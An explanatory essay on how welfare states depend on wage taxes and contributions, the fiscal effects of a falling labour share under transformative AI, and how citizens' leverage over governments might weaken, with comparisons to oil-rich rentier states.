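# How the welfare state could work if AI did most paid work: taxes, public funds, basic income and job guarantees

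## What the welfare state does and how it depends on wages

A welfare state is the set of taxes, social insurance schemes, cash benefits and public services that a state uses to protect people from poverty and risk. Germany started the first national insurance schemes for workers in the 1880s, and most rich countries built the rest of their welfare states in the decades after the Second World War. *Shifting Tides* (Barr 2018) describes the household of those decades as a husband who held one steady job for many years, perhaps for life, and a wife who looked after the family. Taxes on the husband's wages helped fund the system, and his work record entitled the family to much of what it paid out.

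If AI did most paid work, it would cut both ties between the welfare state and wages. No one knows whether that will happen, and people still do most paid work today. But judging proposals for such a world first requires knowing how the welfare state depends on wages now.

Barr's *The Welfare State as Piggy Bank* describes two functions of the welfare state. The "Robin Hood" function relieves poverty and moves income and wealth from rich to poor. The "piggy bank" function moves money from a person's working years to their old age and insures them against bad luck along the way. Barr's 2018 lecture in Malta, *Welfare state*, also lists health, education and social inclusion among the objectives. Raising revenue is hardly an aim in itself, but all these objectives depend on it.

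### Raising the money

Rich countries tax labour mainly through income tax, which falls on wages along with other personal income, and through social security contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes. The employer withholds part of the worker's pay as a contribution, adds its own, and sends both to a public fund for pensions, health care or unemployment benefits. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, income tax and contributions together took an average of 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

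The tax mix below comes from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The shares are for 2023, the latest year with final figures.

| Share of total tax revenue (%) | Germany | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 26.4 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 38.4 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 6.0 | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Value added tax | 18.5 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
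| Other taxes on goods and services | 8.2 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Property taxes | 2.5 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| *All taxes as % of GDP, 2024 (provisional)* | *38.0* | *25.6* | *34.1* |

Income tax and contributions make up about 65% of tax revenue in Germany, 64% in the United States and 49% in the average OECD country. Some of that is not tax on wages, since people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. But in all 29 countries that reported their income tax revenue by source to the OECD (2025), employees' pay was the largest source. Tax on that pay averaged 6.0% of GDP in those countries, and contributions average 8.8% across all OECD countries. Taxes on work therefore come to around 15% of GDP, out of total tax revenue of about 34%, though the sum is rough because the two averages cover different groups of countries.

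The US federal government depends on wages more heavily than that. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's contribution at about three quarters of federal revenue. Payroll taxes supply roughly 36% and personal income tax 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. (Their three quarters seem to include tax on retirement income, which one can regard as pay that workers put off.)

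Germany funds its welfare state mainly through contributions. In November 2026 the combined rate for all branches of social insurance was 42.8% of gross pay, up to a ceiling. The *INSM-Studie* (2026), a projection by an employers' lobby group, puts the rate at 48.8% by 2035 without further reforms. Contributions financed 64.7% of all German social spending in 2024 and taxes 33.5%, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Finanzierungsstruktur der Sozialleistungen 2000*. The 64.7% counts civil servants' pensions and the wages that employers keep paying to sick staff as contributions. The statutory insurance branches alone took in about €649 billion, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Finanzierung des Sozialstaates, Eckdaten 2024*. All German taxes raised €948 billion that year, including €249 billion from wage tax and €302 billion from turnover tax. The tax-funded third of social spending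 therefore depends much less on wages than the two thirds funded by contributions.

A country's welfare state can depend on wages even without social security contributions. Denmark collects almost none and pays for its welfare state out of general taxes, but its income tax on employees' pay alone is 17.1% of GDP, the highest figure among the 29 countries in the OECD's comparison. This dependence has not clearly declined over time. Since 2011, the share of income tax that comes from employees' pay has fallen in 19 of those countries, while the share from capital has mostly grown. But when the average tax take reached a record in 2024, the OECD (2025) attributed the rise to higher revenue from labour taxes.

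### Insurance against job loss, sickness and disability

Private insurers cover car accidents well because they know how often drivers of each age crash. Barr argues for social insurance because insurers lack such statistics for many of life's larger risks. They cannot tell which applicants are about to fall ill or lose their jobs, and for some risks nobody knows the odds. A government can insure people against these risks because it can put everyone into a single pool and change contributions as events unfold. Job loss from AI looks like a risk with unknown odds, since insurers have no record of past losses on which to base premiums.

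Barr also argues that a welfare state would still be necessary if all poverty "could magically be eliminated", because people would still need insurance and help spreading income over their lives. The same argument may apply if AI makes everyone rich. An equal payment to all, however large, gives the same amount to a healthy person and to one who needs round-the-clock care.

The existing schemes insure wages, and people qualify for them by earning wages. In Germany a person normally needs twelve months of contributions in the past thirty months to draw unemployment benefit. The benefit replaces 60% of former net pay, or 67% for parents, usually for no more than a year. In the United States employers pay a payroll tax into state unemployment funds, and most states stop benefits after 26 weeks or sooner. Federal disability insurance requires a sufficient work record as well as a disability.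 These schemes do little for a twenty-two-year-old who has never had a job. Barr wrote in 2018, before the current wave of AI, that fewer workers had an unbroken employment record and that collecting contributions through employers was already covering people less well.

Germany also spends relatively little on unemployment. Of the roughly €1.29 trillion it spent on social benefits in 2024, about 3.5% (€45.5 billion) went to unemployment and €523 billion to sickness and disability, according to labour ministry figures presented by the law professor Peter Axer (2025). Mass job loss would first affect a scheme that Germany built to support a few people at a time, each for a short period.

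### Income in old age

Old-age and survivors' benefits are the largest item in the German budget, at €533 billion. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions and the fund invests little or nothing. A German worker who earns the average wage for a year collects one pension point. When the worker retires, the state multiplies their points by a euro value that broadly follows the wages of people working at that time. US Social Security bases retirement benefits on a person's average earnings over their best 35 years, and normally requires ten years of work before it pays a benefit based on the person's own earnings.

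Past wages determine how much each pensioner is owed, and current wages fund the payments. If wages disappeared, pensioners would still be owed the money, but there would be no cash to pay them. Workplace savings plans, common in the United States, are also funded from wages, but they hold shares and bonds. If profits rose at the expense of pay, people who had already built up such savings would gain, but those too young to have saved would not.

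Taxes already cover part of the cost of German pensions. Federal grants to the pension insurance came to about €98 billion in 2025, according to the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung's *Bundeszuschüsse an die Rentenversicherung* (2026). In 2024 the state put in roughly one euro for every three that came from contributions. Barr recommends going further, with a flat-rate, tax-funded pension for everyone above a certain age who has lived in the country. Canada, Chile, the Netherlands and New Zealand have versions of it. He also raises the possibility of collecting pension contributions as a percentage of what people spend instead of what they earn, which electronic payments would make possible. AI was not the main motive for either idea, but both would work better if wages disappeared than the schemes they amend.

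### Redistribution from rich to poor

The labour market spreads income widely before the government redistributes any of it. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. If a country earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it, the labour share is 60%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains that wages are spread widely because each person has only one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

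The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a distribution is, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, give 0.42 for US incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Moderate taxes on high earners can do a lot to even out incomes when the coefficient is 0.42. If income were as concentrated as share ownership, the same tax rates would leave most people with very little.

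Some of the help for poor households also depends on paid work. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, a large cash benefit for low-income families, pays nothing to people who earn nothing. A government that relied on it during mass job loss would withdraw support from families as they lost their work.

### Health care and education

German health insurance funds raised about €259 billion in contributions in 2024, and long-term care insurance raised another €62 billion. Employees and employers pay most of this, though pensioners also contribute from their pensions. In the United States, more than half of people under 65 get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer, and losing the job often means losing the cover. Payroll taxes also fund the hospital part of Medicare, the public programme for people over 65.

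Barr sees little reason to tie health care to jobs. A pension proportional to past earnings has to be based on contributions, but a hospital treats patients according to their illness, whatever they used to earn. He would rather fund health care from broad taxation or a fixed share of a consumption tax. Health care may be the easiest function of the welfare state to separate from wages, because many countries have largely done so.

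Governments mostly pay for schools from general taxes, and in the United States from local property taxes as well. Education is tied to paid work through its purpose. Barr's lecture gives two reasons for education, "labour-market activity and personal development", and AI would weaken only the first. Student loans are tied to paid work more directly. In the United Kingdom and Australia, graduates repay them as a share of earnings above a threshold, so graduates without earnings do not repay.

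### A recognised place in society

A job gives people colleagues, a routine and social standing. Contributory benefits preserve some of that standing in retirement and illness because recipients have paid in. Germany's constitutional court has treated pension entitlements as a form of property since 1980. Franklin Roosevelt, whose government created US Social Security in 1935, defended payroll taxes by arguing that people who had paid them would feel they had a right to their benefits, and that no later politician could scrap the programme.

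No budget has a line for this function, so plans that start from the budget easily leave it out. It is also separate from the political influence workers have because they can withhold their labour. A person could keep an honoured place in society and lose that influence, or the reverse.

### What transformative AI would change

Transformative AI means AI, with robots, able to do essentially all economically valuable work. A hospital could then run without paid staff, from the surgeons to the cleaners. The word "all" matters more than it seems to, and Growiec and colleagues use a small model to explain why. They write a country's output as

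Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital (buildings, machines, chips and robots), H is human thinking work and AI is the work of AI software. Machines are useless without instructions and instructions without machines, so F needs both, and over time income flows to whichever ingredient is scarce. Suppose AI can do many essential tasks but a few still need a person. However much AI the country adds, human work remains scarce, people crowd into the remaining tasks and the labour share settles well above zero. Now let AI do every essential task. Human work becomes one more source of instructions among many cheap ones, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and in the long run the share of income going to physical capital heads towards 100% and the labour share towards nothing.

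The model deliberately leaves markets and people's preferences unspecified, so it predicts the direction of changes but not their size or timing. A shortage of robots could also favour manual workers for a time. Still, the model suggests that a country where AI did most paid work could have very different public finances from one where AI did all of it, even if daily life in the two looked similar.

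Income that stops going to workers goes to owners, and for tax purposes it comes in two kinds, normal return and rent. If investors can earn 7% elsewhere at a similar risk, nobody will buy a $1 million machine unless it brings in at least $70,000 a year after wear and tear. That $70,000 is the normal return, the profit just large enough to make the investment worth its cost and risk. If the machine brings in $200,000 because its owner holds the only licence to run one, the other $130,000 is rent, or income above the normal return. A tax on the $130,000 leaves the machine worth buying, but a tax that cuts into the $70,000 may not. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents in an AI economy from land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy, and monopoly profits, though they concede that telling rent from normal return is hard in practice. Most OECD countries tax profits more lightly than wages,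 so Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, expect budgets to come under strain even while output grows.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that 2026 may be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, because the share was already declining before today's AI models existed.

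The evidence on jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people was falling faster in exposed occupations, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and that the national statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. A slowdown in first jobs could be an early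 sign that AI is starting to replace office workers, but a weak labour market also causes one.

Forecasters put the larger change decades off. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect AI results from later in the year. The milestone excludes physical work, so it falls short of transformative AI, and a system that can outperform professionals may take years to replace them.

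### The functions and their candidate replacements

Growiec and colleagues survey about a dozen policies for an economy with transformative AI, all of which either raise money or hand out income or assets. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of means or work. Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal stake in productive capital, which they usually cannot sell. A compute tax falls on chips, data centres or the computation they do. A token tax falls on the use of AI models, measured in the small units of text or data by which companies bill for it. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public purposes, could hold shares in AI companies. Two further proposals would provide things that cash may not. One is a job guarantee, a standing public offer of a job at a set wage to anyone who wants one, and the other is public services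 in kind.

| Function | Who performs it now | Proposals that would take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Raising revenue | Workers and employers, through income tax and contributions; consumers, through sales and value added taxes | Higher taxes on consumption, rents and capital; compute and token taxes; returns from a sovereign wealth fund |
| Insuring against job loss, sickness and disability | Contributory insurance funds; employers, through sick pay | Basic income, for the part that is the same for everyone; a job guarantee, for job loss; tax-funded benefits without a contribution record |
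| Moving income to old age | Pay-as-you-go pensions; workplace savings plans | Flat-rate pensions paid from taxes; universal basic capital; basic income |
| Redistributing from rich to poor | The labour market, by paying wages to most adults; progressive income tax; means-tested and in-work benefits | Basic income; universal basic capital; taxes on capital and rents |
| Health care and education | Public services, German health insurance funds, US employers | Tax-funded services in kind, possibly with free access to AI |
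| A recognised place in society | Employers, colleagues and unions; benefits that people have earned | A job guarantee; perhaps an owner's stake through universal basic capital |

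## What happens to public budgets when the labour share falls

A government can respond to a shrinking wage bill by raising the tax rate on wages, but above a certain rate, people cut their hours so much that a further increase brings in less money. The Laffer curve plots revenue against the tax rate, and its peak is the most the tax can raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out where the peak lies for a tax on wages and how it moves as the labour share falls.

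### The ceiling on wage taxes

Their starting point is a textbook formula for a country's output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1. If employers compete for workers, an hour of work earns what it adds to output, and total wages come to exactly 1−α of output. So 1−α is the labour share. A flat tax at rate τ on all wages raises

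R = τ × (1−α) × Y

The tax also shrinks Y, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. The elasticity of labour supply, ε, measures by how much. With ε = 0.5, a 1% cut in take-home pay per hour makes people work about 0.5% less. Korinek and Lockwood write this as L = L₀(1−τ)^ε, where L₀ is the amount of work people would do without the tax. If capital stays fixed and Y₀ is output without the tax, revenue becomes

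R = (1−α) × Y₀ × τ × (1−τ)^(ε(1−α))

Raising τ takes more of each dollar of wages but leaves fewer dollars to tax. The two effects balance where 1−τ = ε(1−α)τ, which gives the rate that raises the most money:

τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1−α))

Revenue is always τ(1−α) of output, so at this rate the government collects

R/Y = (1−α) / (1 + ε(1−α))

An even higher rate would take a larger share of output, but output would fall so much that the government would collect less revenue.

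With a labour share of 57% and ε = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 1.285, so the best rate is 78% and the ceiling is 44% of output. The table repeats the calculation for lower labour shares. Its last column shows the wage tax a government would need to raise 15% of output, which is roughly what OECD countries collect from work today.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate, % of output | Tax rate needed to raise 15% of output |
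|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 78% | 44% | 26% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% | 38% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% | 75% |

No government comes near the 44% ceiling. Reaching it would require a 78% tax on all wages, from the first dollar earned, whereas real tax systems tax low earnings little or not at all and keep their top rates for the highest ones. The 44% is also a share of output after the tax has reduced it. At a 78% rate, people would do less than half the work they would do untaxed, and output would be about 35% lower, so the ceiling is only 29% of untaxed output. These figures assume capital stays fixed, but businesses would soon buy fewer machines with fewer people to run them. If capital fell in proportion to labour, the ceiling would be 38% of output instead of 44%.

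Governments today raise far less than the ceiling, but that gap would close quickly as the labour share fell. At a labour share of 20%, raising what OECD countries now raise from work would take a 75% tax on all wages. Below a labour share of about 16%, no tax rate would raise that much. The assumed value of ε hardly matters at a labour share of 20%, because any elasticity between 0 and 1 puts the ceiling between 17% and 20% of output.

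### A smaller share of a larger economy

All of this concerns shares of output, and AI might make output much larger. Korinek and Lockwood note that total pay could rise or fall as the labour share drops. If the share fell from 57% to 40%, output would have to grow by 43% for workers to earn as much in total. If it fell to 20%, output would have to be 2.85 times as large.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on AI, makes the most optimistic use of this point. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far the US labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped. It starts from 2023, when the labour share was 57%, the average tax rate on labour income was 17%, and revenue was about $4.7 trillion (federal taxes only, to judge by the size). It assumes that GDP grows at its 2004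 to 2024 average pace. For every dollar of wages lost as the labour share falls, it subtracts 17 cents of revenue, and it assumes that the profits replacing those wages yield no extra tax.

On these assumptions, the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in one year for revenue to drop below its starting level. For revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to fall to about 47% in the second year and about 21% by the tenth. ITIF considers such a fall close to implausible, since the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

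The starting level of the labour share depends on what is counted, and people who disagree about whether it has already fallen are often using different measures. The 49.6% for late 2026 covers only employees' pay and benefits. Measures that also count part of self-employed people's income as labour income are higher. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, leaves out depreciation and taxes and finds that labour's share of the rest is close to its historical average of 69%.

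Most of ITIF's result comes from its growth rate. Revenue rises from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in the first year if the labour share holds, which implies growth of about 4.3%, a rate that must include inflation. Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP and the tax rate on wages is also 17%, so the labour share can fall by one point for each percent of GDP that comes from growth since the start before revenue drops below its starting level. After ten years at 4.3%, about 34% of GDP comes from that growth, so the share can fall 34 points to about 23%, close to ITIF's 21%. At 2% a year, roughly the US growth rate after inflation, the figure is only 18%, and revenue starts to lose purchasing power once the share drops below about 39%.

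Keeping revenue constant is also a weak test. In the tenth year of ITIF's calculation, the government still collects $4.7 trillion, but the economy is 50% larger, so revenue has fallen from 17% of GDP to about 11%. Whether that would be a problem depends on whether public spending has to keep up with the economy. For example, Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR, 2026), projects that if benefits other than the state pension rose only with prices, spending on them would be 3.1% of GDP in 2075–76, against 6.4% if they rose with earnings. The payments would also lose more than half their value relative to earnings, and the OBR expects more relative poverty as a result.

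American governments have mostly prevented that. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, find no trend over the past six decades in federal revenue relative to GDP, or in spending on benefits outside Social Security and the big health programmes. AI could make this easier. Public services tend to get more expensive as wages elsewhere rise, but that pressure might reverse if AI did the work in hospitals and offices.

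### Why other forecasts are gloomier

For the United States, most of the 2026 forecasts agree with ITIF that AI would help the budget at first. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation jump in productivity would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) puts the improvement at $2.2 trillion by 2036. But Harris and colleagues find that five side effects of AI could cancel more than half of the improvement. Retired people might live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers might need income support, interest rates could rise, an AI arms race could push up defence spending, and income would move from wages to more lightly taxed capital. GDP growth affects their results more than anything else, and nobody can forecast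 it well. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official US projections, assumes AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade.

Dynan and colleagues start from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later, and add four scenarios for what AI might do. The first row of the table below is the CBO's projection, and the next four are these scenarios. The last row is a variant of the mass-displacement scenario in which the extra income goes to both labour and capital and is taxed at 25.9%, the average rate for the richest fifth of households.

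| What AI does over 30 years | Extra productivity growth a year | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the CBO's projection | none | 175 |
| Raises all incomes in proportion | 0.5 points | 136 |
| Raises only the incomes of the richest fifth | 0.5 points | 126 |
| The same, and 2% of workers lose their jobs | 0.5 points | 126 |
| Displaces 6% of workers for good; all gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth | 1 point | 126 |
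| The same, with the gains taxed at 25.9% | 1 point | 81 |

Doubling the growth rate does not improve the US debt any further when the gains go to capital, because the US taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the tax on new investments that earn only a normal return at about 10%. Existing assets and rents face about 28%, because companies pay 21% of their profits and owners then pay roughly 9% of the rest in capital gains tax. An equal mix of the two gives an average of 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel conclude that the taxation of capital matters more for the debt than any special tax on AI.

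These figures look better than they should for two reasons. In the scenario where all incomes rise together, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues themselves suspect that Congress would not let spending fall that far behind. And the largest job loss in the table is 6% of workers, far short of AI doing most paid work.

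*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) simulates two economies, one in which AI displaces 10% of workers and one in which it replaces all human labour. The outcome depends heavily on what AI costs. If a few companies own the AI and charge what they like, most of the lost wages become profits, and the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on wages. If AI is cheap and anyone can use it, competition pushes down both prices and profits. Households might live better, but the dollar value of economic activity would fall, and tax revenue would fall with it.

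That second possibility undermines ITIF's calculation more than any argument about jobs does. ITIF's assumption that the new profits yield no tax looks cautious, and it would be about right if AI were cheap. But GDP in dollars would then be unlikely to keep growing at 4.3% a year, and without that growth even a small fall in the labour share reduces revenue.

Outside the United States, many of the profits would also go to foreign companies. Ieong and colleagues, writing for the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country. Total tax revenue over ten years was roughly flat in the best case and fell by up to 15% in the worst, equal to a year and a half of taxes. With modest support for displaced workers the loss reached 28%, because that support cost almost as much as the missing revenue. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow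 AI Innovation* objects that a group that campaigned to pause AI development funds the Windfall Trust, though ITIF itself promotes the spread of AI. The same article argues that most countries' budgets would change very little if domestic companies and consumers kept most of the gains, but a country that buys its AI from abroad cannot count on keeping them.

ITIF is probably right that a slow decline in the labour share, like the one since the 1950s, would not cause a crisis in US public finances. There could still be a crisis if AI did most paid work, because the labour share of about 21% that ITIF treats as an extreme case could then be ordinary.

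### A test bill for the proposals

A fixed cost makes it easier to compare ways of paying for a welfare state without wages. The test bill used here is the cost of paying every US adult $12,000 a year. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the test bill is about $3.2 trillion a year. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying $15,000 to every person would cost more than $5 trillion. Reducing that payment to $12,000 and leaving out children, who are about a fifth of the population, also gives roughly $3.2 trillion.

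The payment is modest, at about three quarters of the poverty line for someone living alone and about half the average Social Security retirement benefit. Its total cost is still 10% of the 2026 US GDP of about $32 trillion. The next table compares this cost with federal receipts in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September.

| Federal receipts, fiscal 2025 | $ trillion (rounded) | Share of receipts | Test bill as a multiple |
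|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2.66 | 51% | 1.2 |
| Payroll taxes | 1.75 | 33% | 1.8 |
| Corporate income tax | 0.45 | 9% | 7 |
| Customs duties, excise taxes and other | 0.38 | 7% | 8 |
| *Total* | *5.23* | *100%* | *0.6* |

The test bill is larger than the whole income tax and seven times the corporate tax.

It also comes on top of whatever revenue the government loses. Suppose AI cut the labour share from 57% to 20% while GDP stayed at $32 trillion. About $11.8 trillion a year would go to owners instead of workers. The Treasury's loss would depend on the difference between the tax rate on those wages and the rate on the owners' income.

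| Tax rate on the lost wages | Loss if owners pay nothing on the new income | Loss if owners pay 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (ITIF's average for all labour income) | $2.0 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 25.9% (average for the richest fifth) | $3.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The higher rate would be the better guide if AI replaced well-paid office workers first. With the test bill included, the government would need between $3.4 trillion and $6.3 trillion a year in new money, or 11% to 20% of GDP, before subtracting any savings from benefits the payment might replace.

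Growth would make a basic income easier to fund only if the payment rose more slowly than GDP. If GDP doubled, paying each adult $12,000 would cost 5% of GDP instead of 10%, but the payment would be worth half as much relative to the average income. If Congress raised it in line with GDP, the cost would stay at 10%.

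## Where the public's leverage comes from and what AI changes

A government that could raise 11% to 20% of GDP in new money would not have to spend it on people who no longer work unless someone could make it do so. The public's leverage is the ability of ordinary citizens to make governments and AI developers act differently, either by withholding something, as strikers withhold their labour, or by imposing a penalty, as voters do when they throw out a government. AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

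Two works argue that people would lose much of this leverage if nobody needed their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because neither can run without them. They worry that people could lose influence as AI took over their roles one by one, even if every AI model were aligned. An aligned model reliably does what its users, its developers and the law intend, including when nobody is checking. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in ordinary people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens.

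### How people press governments and companies

A government that relies on taxing wages collects more when people are healthy and educated, so it has a financial reason to fund schools even if it cares little about its citizens' welfare. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to rulers' need for labour, taxes and soldiers. If AI companies paid most of the tax, the same incentive would lead the government to put power stations and data centres first. As a rough gauge, Drago and Laine suggest that a country would be showing symptoms of the curse if the share of its revenue from AI companies approached the share that oil states get from oil, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

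Workers have leverage because they can withhold their labour. A union can shut a port, and a programmer can leave for a competitor, which is why technology companies offer high salaries and free meals. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon using AI, and the company let the contract lapse. Google would have had less reason to listen if AI could have replaced the protesters cheaply. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they are free to stop working. The plantations of the American South could not run without enslaved people, who had no legal right to refuse.

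People also influence companies through what they buy. Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, so companies mostly make what households want. Boycotts account for little of this influence, and Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the everyday choices millions of people make between products. People who lost their wages would lose that influence unless they got money some other way. Even with that money, they would have little influence over an AI developer that sold mainly to other businesses.

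Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police come from the population they control, and they can refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces held back while about 70,000 people marched against the government, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Civil servants can refuse more quietly, by delaying an order or leaking it. Kulveit and colleagues think that autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would let a government do without much of this cooperation and spot unrest before it grew.

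The public's formal channels of influence are votes, courts and local permits. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which maps how people, states, companies and AI act on one another, lists consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and litigation as people's levers over companies. It assigns regulation, antitrust enforcement, taxation and procurement to the state, so ordinary people influence those mainly by voting. Local officials also have leverage, because a company building a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit.

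People can vote and sue without having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less and less. Politicians would depend on AI to draft and explain laws, citizens would struggle to follow what their government was doing, and a government that needed nothing from its citizens would risk little by cutting back their rights. The main question is whether votes and courts have power of their own or depend on the power of taxpayers, strikers and soldiers.

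Generous benefits would not by themselves protect the public's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lived on state payments, they would lose their economic hold over the state, and it would gain one over them. A ministry can pressure someone by threatening to stop their only income, which it cannot do to a person who lives on wages.

### Oil states as a test

Both works rely on the claim that states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Political scientists have spent decades testing it on oil producers. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from its citizens. Hossein Mahdavy published the first modern study of such states, mostly about Iran, in 1970, and a 1987 volume edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made the idea widely known. In the usual account, oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and reward supporters,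 and people who pay little tax make few demands.

The statistical evidence that natural resources hold back democracy is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, would not be mistaken for effects of oil. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy, and concluded that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited from their resources or been unaffected.

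*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data. Michael Ross had argued in 2001 that oil revenue helps autocrats stay in power. The new analysis found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing $500 or more. The oil states that Haber and Menaldo studied had become slightly more democratic, but the rest of the world had democratized much more.

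Andersen and Ross seem to have the stronger argument. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, so most of the two centuries in the data contain almost no oil. They also have an explanation for the date. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money went to the governments instead.

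This complicates proposals to replace wage taxes with taxes on AI profits. Oil became a political problem when governments took control of the rents, and a government that taxed AI profits heavily would be in a similar position. Leaving the money with the companies would hardly help either, since the public would then depend on firms it cannot vote out.

However, the finding is too narrow to fully support the comparison with AI. It concerns dictatorships that remained dictatorships, and does not show that oil money turns established democracies into autocracies. All of these states also still needed human workers to staff their ministries, armies and oil fields.

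Oil money does not always lead to neglect, either. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s and later earned similar resource rents, slightly above $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Oman.

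Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. An autocrat with oil has little economic reason to provide welfare, but may do so to avoid being overthrown. If they are right, the threat of revolt can partly replace taxation as a source of public leverage. Drago and Laine accept this for the Gulf monarchies but doubt that it would hold with AI, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would have much less to fear from an uprising.

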